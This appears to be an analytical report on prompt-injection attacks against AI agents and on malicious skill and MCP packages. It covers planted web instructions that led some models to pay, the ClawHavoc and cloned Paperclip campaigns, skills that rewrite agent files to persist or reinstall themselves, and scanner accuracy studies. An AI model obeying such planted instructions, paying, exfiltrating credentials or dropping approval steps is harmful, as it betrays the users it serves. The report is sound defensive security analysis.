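An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but making 1,000 attempts raises it back to about 63%. An attacker may therefore be able to offset a tenfold improvement in the model by sending ten times as many emails.

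Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the risk when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in only about 43% of them.

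The first coding test of Fable 5.1 shows the same effect. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts overall but never in nine of the 40 scenarios, so the successes must have been concentrated in the other 31. At that overall rate, the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts in every scenario.

Older results also show success rates rising with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% for ten attempts, fairly close to the reported figure, and 99% for 100, far above it. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a constrained coding environment,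 none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

The formula underestimates the risk when the attacker learns from failure, because p rises from one attempt to the next. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections worked on GPT-5.5 0.49% of the time. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on about 27% of tasks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 65%. For Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73%, but the attacker succeeded on only 31%, probably because the tasks differed so much in difficulty that retrying and rewriting the injections could not compensate.

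Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since the same email can reach a thousand inboxes. If 1% of the agents reading those inboxes follow the email's instructions on average, the attacker can expect ten successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The actual number can vary much more when all thousand people use the same agent with the same settings, because hundreds of the agents may follow the instructions, or almost none.

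### The four July 2026 demonstrations

The four attacks on agents that researchers published in July 2026 count as tests. They showed what an attacker could do, but they are not evidence of how often anyone does it.

The company Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. According to Constantin, Claude for Chrome had nine built-in tasks that ran in response to a click, but it never checked that the click came from a person. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who let the agent act without asking.

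This attack required the user to have already installed a malicious extension. It exploited an ordinary software bug, a missing check in the program around the model, so a model that never obeyed planted text would have been just as exposed. Another of the four demonstrations involved poisoned memory, where the model's handling of untrusted content matters much more. It would therefore make little sense to combine all four into one vulnerability rate.

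### Planted instructions on live websites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes two criminal campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the public web. Both used search results to attract agents and contained instructions that human visitors wouldn't see.

One campaign used a site that imitated the documentation of a programming library. Hidden text on the site instructed agents to buy a $3 license key, supposedly needed to fix an error. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* linked the site's creator to ten code repositories that led to similar pages. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed models to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first.

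Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of models that paid doesn't measure the chance that an agent on the web would pay.

In the DeBank test, the result depended on what else the model was given. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler supplied the official one for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when other web pages were available but the official address was not, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page.

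It is unknown whether any real agent paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person, because the page showed human visitors the same payment options. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate, to avoid triggering fraud alerts or exceeding an agent's spending limit.

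OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, later stated that the campaigns had caused financial losses. Zscaler had documented no such losses among users of agents, but it may have encouraged the mistake by describing its sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact". Anyone counting incidents from such a monitor would have recorded a theft when the evidence was two websites and a laboratory test.

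Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against malicious websites. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, published *Fooling AI Agents*, another report of instructions planted on live sites. The pages themselves are good evidence that some attackers have adopted the method. A large web crawl could count such pages more systematically, but it wouldn't show which agents had opened them or what the agents did next.

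### Detections and actual harm

Security companies also count suspicious text as it passes through their products. One of them, Check Point, found that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026).

The increase probably reflects some real growth in attacks, but agents may also have read more web pages per task, Check Point may have improved its detector, or customers may have run more security tests of their own. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts, about half of the detections behind the 1% figure would be false alarms. Check Point's customers also aren't a random sample of people who use agents.

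Detecting an attack doesn't show that it caused harm, and detected attacks differ in how far they got. The phishing emails that Barracuda found in October contained text aimed at AI assistants, but that doesn't establish that an assistant obeyed it. In the case of the planted AGENTS.md file, which Forever Security reported the same month, the agent had begun to follow the attacker's instructions before monitoring software stopped it.

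Harm from these attacks is especially hard to count because a hijacked agent can still give its user a normal reply. A low number of reported victims could mean that attacks are rare, that they usually fail, or that people don't notice them. To tell which, investigators would need records linking what an agent read to what it did next.

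## What malicious payloads have been found in skill and plugin hubs?

Hubs provide better evidence than web pages and emails because researchers can download a skill, read its instructions and run its scripts on an isolated machine. They can usually determine what a payload would do, but they know much less about who installed it and what those people lost.

### ClawHavoc

The first large case became public on February 1, 2026, days after OpenClaw took its present name. Koi Security (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, found 341 malicious ones and tied 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Oren Yomtov, a Koi researcher, did the audit with an OpenClaw agent called Alex and validated each finding.

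More than a hundred of the skills were presented as cryptocurrency tools, and others as tools for summarizing YouTube videos or keeping software up to date. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped the name. The documentation looked professional, but the "Prerequisites" section included instructions to install another program, supposedly needed for the skill to work. The Windows instructions led to a password-protected archive. The Mac instructions were to copy a script from a website and paste it into Terminal, the window for typed commands.

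On Windows, the extra program was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month.

Very little of this was specific to agents. Trend Micro, a security company, had documented Atomic Stealer in pirated Mac software the previous September. The version it found behind OpenClaw skills didn't collect the type of file where people commonly store the keys to their AI services. An attacker designing malware for agent users would probably have targeted that file first.

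The skills themselves contained almost nothing harmful. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), published by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, examined a supposed Yahoo Finance skill from the campaign. The skill had almost no code and only told people to download the harmful program from another site, so no antivirus engine flagged it.

*ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, gives a plausible reason why technically skilled people fell for this. People who set up AI tools are used to installing helper programs, so another prerequisite doesn't seem odd.

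### Did the user or the agent install the malware?

Koi Security describes the user reading the prerequisites and installing the malware. Trend Micro found that the agent could do much of this instead. It studied 39 skills, many also on Koi Security's list, that required a fake command-line tool. OpenClaw would open the tool's website, read the installation instructions and, if the model accepted them, run the command itself.

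In Trend Micro's test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the trick and stopped, but with GPT-4o the agent either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Both models are old now, and the company didn't report how many times it ran the test, so this is better evidence that an agent can install the malware than of how often one would.

Even when the agent ran the command, the attack still involved the user. The malware displayed a fake window asking for the Mac's password, then requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Some OpenClaw users might already have granted that permission for their agent. Trend Micro describes the agent as a trusted intermediary because people may be more willing to type a password when their own assistant seems to need it.

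Six of the 341 skills didn't belong to the main campaign. Three used a fake login tool in much the same way. Two were trading skills that worked as advertised, but a command hidden among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker live control of the computer. VirusTotal found that in one of them, the command ran as soon as the agent loaded the script, even if only to read its help text, so the user didn't have to install anything except the skill.

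The sixth, a weather tool called rankaj, fetched real forecasts but also read the file where OpenClaw users typically keep their AI keys and sent its contents to an outside address. Unlike Atomic Stealer, it was clearly written with agents in mind, though its method was simple file theft.

### How ClawHub responded

When the campaign began, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. According to Antiy's timeline, the first malicious skill appeared on January 27, and seven accounts published 386 more on January 31.

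After Koi Security's disclosure, Steinberger let signed-in users report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that at least three people had reported. Volunteers and staff removed others by hand. Antiy called the reporting feature necessary but far from sufficient. That seems right, because reporting works only after several people have noticed a problem.

The removals were also incomplete. On February 5, Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still online, with 14,285 downloads in total. The security company Snyk had reported a fake "clawhub" skill with 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it on February 3, and Snyk found a new variant later the same day.

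Removing a skill from the hub did not protect people who had already run the malware. Atomic Stealer copies data and sends it to the attacker, so victims would have had to change their passwords and move their cryptocurrency.

### Why the totals differ

Articles about ClawHavoc give several totals, which look like successive readings of one growing number but aren't.

| Total | Source and date | What it counts |
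|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi Security, February 1 | Malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub |
| 1,184 | Antiy, February 5 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, including removed ones |
| 824 | Koi Security, February 16 | Malicious skills found by continued scanning, after the hub had passed 10,700 skills |

Antiy's total of 1,184 malicious packages is the largest, though it came before the second largest. Antiy searched the hub's history, so its total includes packages that visitors could no longer find. The 1,184 packages came from only 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067 of them. The total therefore depends heavily on how many near-identical packages those two accounts uploaded, and is a poor guide to the number of separate attacks.

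Koi Security's count rose from 341 to 824 for a different reason. The company kept scanning while the hub nearly quadrupled in size. Malicious skills more than doubled but grew more slowly than the hub, so the share of skills found to be malicious fell, which the two totals alone don't show. The 824 also include every malicious skill Koi Security had found, not only those in ClawHavoc.

Counts of malicious skills also depend on the definition of "malicious". *ClawdPwned* checked 2,556 skills against a published list of risks in language model applications and judged 49 likely to be malicious.

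### Payloads in code and payloads in instructions

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) uses five skills to show how payloads in code differ from payloads in instructions.

In rankaj and one of the trading skills with the hidden command, the payload was code. Once the agent had started the script, the model's judgment could no longer change what the code did. Running the script in a sandbox without the user's keys, or blocking connections to unknown internet addresses, could have limited the damage.

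A skill called wake-up had its payload in its instructions. They described the skill as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents and told each agent to recruit others, while a counter on the skill's server tracked what it called infections. They also had the agent check in every four hours, so the skill's author could send new instructions later. VirusTotal thought it might be an art project or a social experiment. Nobody reported a theft, but an office agent that followed the same instructions could have started recommending an unknown program to colleagues, who would have had reason to trust it.

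Another skill, devinism, was advertised as the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer added lines to AGENTS.md and to SOUL.md, the file that describes the agent's personality. OpenClaw loads both files into the context at the start of every session. The lines could remain after the skill was deleted, and the agent would keep following them with no suspicious program running for antivirus software to find. Devinism's lines were apparently harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to tell an agent to stop asking for approval.

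The fifth skill combined the two kinds. Its documentation included a quick weather command that displayed a forecast but also tried to add a stranger's login key to the computer. The key was useful only if the user or the agent ran the command and the computer accepted remote logins. VirusTotal treated the skill as a proof of concept.

An instruction payload's large disadvantage for an attacker is that the model may refuse to follow it. If the model complies, the attacker can use whatever the agent can already do, including acting in accounts where the user is logged in. ClawHavoc used instructions to get ordinary code onto a computer. This required neither the agent's accounts nor its tools, and the instructions worked equally well when a person followed them.

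### Unit 42's five skills

The reports published in February prompted ClawHub to start screening skills with VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the hub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that neither scanner had blocked.

One account published two of them on May 17, both posing as assistants for TradingView, a charting service for investors. They used almost the same method as ClawHavoc, in which a false prerequisite leads to a page on another site with a command to paste into Terminal. The command used a new server and installed a Mac password stealer other than Atomic Stealer. According to Unit 42's description, either a user or an agent could have run the command. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of the skills and returned no verdict on the other.

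The third, omnicogg, claimed to connect an agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify. It delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server that the February campaign used. The attacker had padded one of its files with meaningless characters until it was too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had publicly disclosed the skill in March, and the hub could have acted on that report, but people could still download the skill in mid-May.

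The other two skills made money without stealing passwords. They used the authority that users had given their agents, one to give advice and the other to spend money.

The first, money-radar, offered comparisons of banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product had a referral link, which earns someone a commission when a customer signs up, and the skill's instructions required the agent to always use these links.

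The user only had to install the skill and ask for advice. The agent then fetched the publisher's list and gave an answer that looked like a considered recommendation. The harm is that the publisher chose the advice for profit while the user thought the agent had compared the options. Referral links are common and often legitimate, so a malware scanner has little to find. Because the agent fetched the list afresh each time, the publisher could change the recommendations later without updating the skill.

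With money-radar, the person wouldn't have been looking for a particular product until the agent suggested it, whereas ordinary malware can replace a link that someone was already about to click.

The last skill, letssendit, had agents take part in launching a cryptocurrency token. As Unit 42 describes the scheme, it worked in four steps:

1. Each agent that had the skill sent some of the cryptocurrency SOL to a wallet belonging to the operator.
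2. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought the new token first. Its price followed a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy, so the first buyer paid the least.
3. The operator allocated tokens to the agents, and the token went on public sale.
4. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand and push up the price, at which point the operator could sell.

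The scheme needed agents with money and permission to spend it. A password stealer can also empty a wallet, but it can't easily create the appearance of many willing investors. Both the agents' owners and strangers who had never installed anything could lose money.

Unit 42 calls letssendit a novel documented case of someone using a network of agents to inflate a token's price. Unit 42 didn't report how many agents joined or how much money anyone lost, so the case is good evidence of how the scheme was designed, but not that it worked.

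After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts that had published them.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious later

A hub can check a skill, find nothing wrong and still distribute malware, because the publisher may change the files afterwards. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documented such a case in August 2026 on skills.sh, a hub run by the software company Vercel.

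On July 2, an attacker created a GitHub organization with almost the same name as the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the tool's entire source code, including its skills. By July 5, the copied skills were on skills.sh, still clean, and people began installing them. On July 6, the attacker added malicious code to the surrounding project, and on July 11 added a malicious set-up guide to the skills, which ranked eighth on the hub's trending list that day. The skills had kept their names and install counts, so the malicious versions benefited from the reputation of the clean ones.

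The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful instructions were in the set-up guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills referred the agent to other skills that led to this guide, so a person could read one of them in full without finding a harmful command. The guide also described its method as the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine package.

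An agent that followed the guide downloaded and ran a program that searched more than a hundred places for credentials. The program looked for login keys, cloud accounts, database passwords and the settings of AI coding tools, then sent what it found to the attacker. The user had to install the skill and ask for something that required Paperclip. The agent could then complete the theft without the user pasting anything into a terminal.

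This attack combined both kinds of payload. The agent followed instructions to fetch the program, which then stole the credentials. On July 30, the attacker added another route, in which installing the copied Paperclip project was enough to start the malware.

The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks after they turned malicious. Zenity Labs reported them on August 1 or 2, and Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and code within 12 hours. Copies may remain in other people's projects and on users' machines.

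Zenity Labs found other malicious skills that were harder to remove than ordinary ones (Zenity, 2026). One had the agent change its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another uninstalled Claude's official tool for creating skills and replaced it without telling the user.

### What 1.7 million installs means

By August 2, the counters for the cloned Paperclip skills added up to more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected, but there are several reasons to expect far fewer than 1.7 million.

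The hub counts installs rather than users, and the total combines the install counts for a whole family of skills. A developer who installed six of them on two computers would add 12 to the total. Automated systems that set up a new machine for every job could add many more. The attacker might also have inflated the counts, since a high count gets a skill onto the trending list, although Zenity Labs reported no evidence of this.

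Some people installed the skills while the files were still clean, before July 11. Others installed a malicious version, but their agents may never have opened the set-up guide. Zenity Labs therefore advises treating a computer as compromised if there is evidence that the malware ran on it, and treating an installation without that evidence as an exposure to investigate.

The ClawHub download figures need the same caution, because the 7,743 downloads of the fake "clawhub" skill could include researchers, automated scanners and people who stopped when they reached the prerequisites. Download counts can also miss victims who copy a skill from another site.

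A November case shows how copies further complicate the numbers. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR Security found an attacker publishing supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills, each with a hidden password stealer for Windows. One skill ran the stealer during installation, and a plugin version ran it out of sight with elevated permissions, so neither relied on manipulating a model.

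The attacker's original account was gone by November 26, but AIR Security still counted 487 public code repositories containing the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies that GitHub users make of a project. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access token to add the malware to them. The count measures how widely the files had spread, not the number of victims or separate attacks.

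### Malicious MCP packages

MCP servers give attackers a similar opportunity, because people often install them from public code libraries. The best-known case, which predates ClawHavoc, is postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the service Postmark. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the package was secretly copying every message to its developer.

The developer had taken Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked properly, but the next one added a single line that blind-copied every email to an outside address. Postmark said it was not involved and had not published its own MCP server on npm.

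The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17, so the 15 clean versions covered about two days. These dates don't support Koi Security's account that users came to trust the tool over a long period before it turned malicious.

Estimates of the harm are weak. Koi Security assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each of those represented one organization. It then assumed that these 300 organizations each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails daily. The company calls this a guess. The package had 1,643 downloads in all, and nobody has established how many led to a stolen email.

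Once someone had installed the malicious version, the attack worked without any mistake by the user or the agent. The agent asked the server to send an ordinary email, the server added a recipient the model never saw, and the agent received confirmation that the email had been sent. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi Security made contact, but installed copies still worked and would have kept copying emails to the added address.

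Straiker, another security company, found a second case in early 2026. Someone had cloned an MCP server for the Oura Ring health tracker and used the clone to deliver a password stealer. Victims could find the clone through an MCP registry, a GitHub search or a recommendation. As in ClawHavoc, the agent tool was used mainly to get a familiar kind of malware onto a computer.

An MCP server can also carry its payload in instructions. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described a campaign, still active on August 12, in which an attacker spread a server called productivity-suite through pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects on GitHub). The server offered text formatting and summarizing, and at first it appeared to do nothing else.

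After three tool calls, the server began sending the agent different instructions, telling it to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history. Someone who tested the server once or twice would have seen nothing wrong. Invariant Labs had warned about this kind of later change in April 2025, and attackers had now used it in a real campaign.

The attack works only if the model follows instructions from a tool, so a model that refused them would protect its user's keys. It would still have leaked every email it sent through postmark-mcp, because that leak didn't depend on the model following malicious instructions.

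## How common are malicious skills, and how well does screening catch them?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are dangerous or malicious range from about 0.1% to nearly half of those studied. Most of the difference arises because some studies count risky patterns, while others count serious flaws, scanner warnings or skills proven to do harm. The figures also depend on which hub a study examined and when, because attackers favor some hubs and upload malicious skills in large batches.

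### What the studies count

Studies of risky patterns give some of the highest figures. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and found "vulnerabilities" in 26.1% of them. The term covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm without anyone intending it, because their scanner couldn't reliably tell these apart. A skill counts as vulnerable if it installs another program without specifying a version, or has more permissions than it needs. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because they deliberately do many of the things the scanner looks for. Liu, Wang and colleagues thought only 5.2% of all skills had patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent.

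In early February 2026, Snyk found that 13.4% of 3,984 skills had at least one critical issue, meaning signs of prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). The team confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand, equal to 1.9% of the skills, but didn't have time to review everything the scanner had flagged. That same week, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. Both teams examined the same hub, so the gap between 1.9% and 12% probably reflects how much each reviewed.

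Snyk also found issues at other severity levels in 1,467 skills. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly cites this figure as 1,467 malicious payloads, about 19 times as many as Snyk confirmed.

The highest figure comes from the hubs' own scanners. In March, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that these scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers checked whether the skills in 2,887 flagged cases made sense in their GitHub projects, and only 15 cases still looked suspicious. A skill that restarts servers, for example, looks alarming on its own but normal in a project for managing servers.

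Those 15 are 0.52% of the flagged cases, not of all skills, a distinction that is easy to miss in the paper's abstract. The method could also clear some malicious skills. For example, the attacker who cloned Paperclip in July copied the whole project, so the skills would have fitted well with the rest of it. However, the researchers also consider a project's age and popularity, which might have exposed a new copy.

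The share can vary just as much within a single set of skills. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, an October study of 6,309 listings on ClawHub and SkillsMP, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that 70% could do something consequential, such as run commands or read credentials. They judged that 49% carried some risk, such as private data leaving the computer. Only 5.4% received a threat verdict, with 206 listings judged malicious and 132 suspicious.

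Even the 5.4% are skills worth investigating, not proven attacks. An AI model produced the verdicts, and when the researchers repeated 89 scans, 84% of the verdicts stayed the same. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly offensive tools, which security testers also use. The researchers have not yet reported how many of the flagged listings are malicious. They read in full 140 randomly chosen listings that the model had judged harmless and found no threats, so the scan probably misses few.

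### 157 confirmed cases among 98,380 skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, set out to count only skills that they could show to be malicious. The February study has the same first author as the survey that found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills, and it used the same two hubs, SkillsMP and skills.rest. This time the team ran the suspicious skills and recorded what they did. It narrowed down the 98,380 skills it had collected in January in three steps:

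1. A program searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, and a language model read the instructions for attempts to manipulate an agent. Together they flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The team ran each flagged skill several times on an isolated system stocked with fake passwords and keys. Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
3. Two researchers independently examined the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

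The 157 malicious skills make up 0.16% of the collection. In the earlier survey, the share of skills with patterns that strongly suggested malice was more than thirty times higher. Most of the difference probably comes from the later study running the skills and having people check the results, though SkillsMP had also grown almost fivefold in the month between the two collections. Most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious were harmless tools with security functions, such as password managers. The hubs removed all 157 malicious skills after the team reported them.

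The true number is higher, though nobody knows by how much. The team examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills it had not confirmed. In 93.2% of them, it found code that runs only under certain conditions, and the one-minute tests had not triggered it. The paper calls this code "dormant malware" in one place and "potential threats" in another. If all of it were malicious, the share of malicious skills would rise from the confirmed 0.16% to about 4%. But ordinary programs also contain plenty of such code, and the researchers never saw the code in these skills do harm. So 4% is closer to an upper limit for the flagged skills than to an estimate.

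When Wang and colleagues later tried to repeat the detection, they could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and the study's public scanner detected just six of those. This suggests that the scanner may have missed many other malicious skills. It casts little doubt on the 157, since two people had checked each one and the hubs agreed to remove them.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1%. Each impersonated a different brand, but all shared 26 identical lines. The publisher promised users in the text that their credentials would never leave their control, while the skills installed a program from an outside server. Without this publisher, the share of skills confirmed as malicious would have been 0.07%.

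Liu and colleagues describe two main types of malicious skill. They found 110 "data thieves", which download and run outside code, usually to collect passwords and keys, and 16 "agent hijackers", which try to override the agent's other instructions. Eight skills did both, and the remaining 23 did neither.

One hijacker, an email skill, contained an instruction to copy every message to an outside address without asking or telling the user. Another contained an instruction not to use the agent's tool for asking the user questions. Such instructions are harder to spot than the data thieves' downloads. The 26 shared lines would have been enough to identify more than half of all the malicious skills.

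### Differences between hubs and months

Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills from seven hubs, flagged 620 and confirmed 400 (0.27%) as malicious by hand. They reported their findings to the hubs, which had not yet responded. They found 230 malicious skills among ClawHub's 37,858 listings (0.61%) and seven among the 30,789 on skills.sh (0.02%). Both listing totals include duplicates. The team used the same method on both hubs, so the definition of "malicious" can't explain the more than twentyfold difference.

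A third large study, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026), found a slightly lower rate. The researchers scanned about 134,000 skills from three hubs, reviewed 359 that their detector had flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious, about 0.1% of the total. They looked mainly for malicious instructions rather than malicious code and set the detector to raise few alarms, so they would have missed more malicious skills. The paper reports that 83% of the detector's alarms were correct, but 131 out of 359 is only 36%, or 59% with the offensive tools that the researchers counted separately.

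The month of a count matters because a few accounts can upload hundreds of skills in a day, as happened on ClawHub at the end of January. A count of malicious skills made just after such an upload will be much higher than one made the week before, even if the number of attackers hasn't changed. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 real malicious skills, including many that ClawHub had already removed. Two accounts had published 81% of them, and 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite, the method used in ClawHavoc.

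| Study | Skills | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | Warnings from the hub's own scanners | 46.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, survey | 31,132, December 2025 | Risky patterns of any kind | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, February 2026 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309, July–August 2026 | Malicious or suspicious verdict from a model | 5.4% |
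| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, February 2026 | Malice confirmed by hand, after a partial review | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108, seven hubs | Malice confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues, February study | 98,380, January 2026 | Malice confirmed by running the skill and by hand | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | About 134,000, three hubs | Malice confirmed by hand, mainly in instructions | 0.1% |

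The three largest studies of confirmed malicious skills found fairly similar rates, between 0.1% and 0.3%. These are minimum figures, because people reviewed only the skills that a scanner had already flagged. They also count skills listed on the hubs rather than installs, so they don't reflect that one malicious skill on a trending list can do more damage than many that nobody opens.

### Why most alarms are false

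When malicious skills are this rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, about the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed in their February study. A scanner that catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would catch 144 malicious skills, miss 16, and raise 4,992 false alarms. Only about one in 36 of its 5,136 alarms would be correct. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need 856 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

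In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r is the share of those that the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Catching every malicious skill would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 2.8% to 3.1%, while cutting the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 22%. For a hub with few reviewers, reducing false alarms is much more useful than catching the last 16 malicious skills, although those skills still put anyone who installs them at risk.

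The formula also explains why a scanner's alarms are more often correct in tests than on hubs. Researchers often test scanners on equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills. In such a test, about 95% of the example scanner's alarms would be correct. Wang and colleagues report such a drop for their own scanner, from 95% of alarms correct on a balanced set of 200 skills to 65% across the seven hubs.

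That drop was smaller than the formula predicts. The scanner had wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless skills in the balanced test. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms across the hubs, but it raised only 220. The likely reason is that the harmless skills in the test were popular ones from ClawHub. Pandey and colleagues found that popular skills tend to do more, and so carry more risk, while about half of all listings were little more than advice or reference text. A scanner is much less likely to wrongly flag a style guide than a skill that installs software.

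Static scanners that match fixed patterns do much worse. Even if Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner had caught all 157 confirmed malicious skills in the collection from Liu and colleagues' February study, only 1.1% of its alarms would have been correct. Its false alarms included routine clean-up commands and made-up passwords in test files.

A small company had a similar experience with NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, which it ran on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files (Alfred and Bob, 2026, *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*). The scanner raised 276 high or critical findings. Seven pointed to real weaknesses, none of them malicious, and the other 269 were false. Some of the false findings came from skills that quoted a typical injection phrase to warn the agent against it. The scanner did block nine out of ten malicious skills that the company had written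 as a test, so its high catch rate did not mean that its alarms were reliable.

### How the scanners compare

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills. These included the 703 real ones and 3,214 that a language model wrote to cover many types of attack. They ran each generated skill in a sandbox and kept it only if its malicious behavior worked or an agent recognized and refused it. They also used 4,000 harmless skills to measure false alarms.

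| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Real malicious skills caught | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |

Sentry's scanner had the highest overall detection rate, 98.4%, but it also wrongly flagged 937 harmless skills. Scanners that use a language model can judge whether a request fits a skill's stated purpose, so they catch more attacks that consist of instructions. They also more often flag harmless skills that install programs or request access tokens.

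VirusTotal's results depend heavily on which attacks are in the test. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole credentials. Its overall score on the real skills was high because most of them delivered malware. Security companies had also already reported many of these skills, which may have raised the score, since no antivirus engine had flagged ClawHavoc's fake Yahoo Finance skill in February.

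Guo and colleagues warn against judging scanners on real attacks alone. They are right that attackers can change their methods, but they spread their generated skills across 108 combinations of method and goal without trying to match how often attackers use each one. For someone choosing a scanner, the results on real skills are probably the better guide to current attacks. The full results show where the scanner would fail if attackers switched to instructions.

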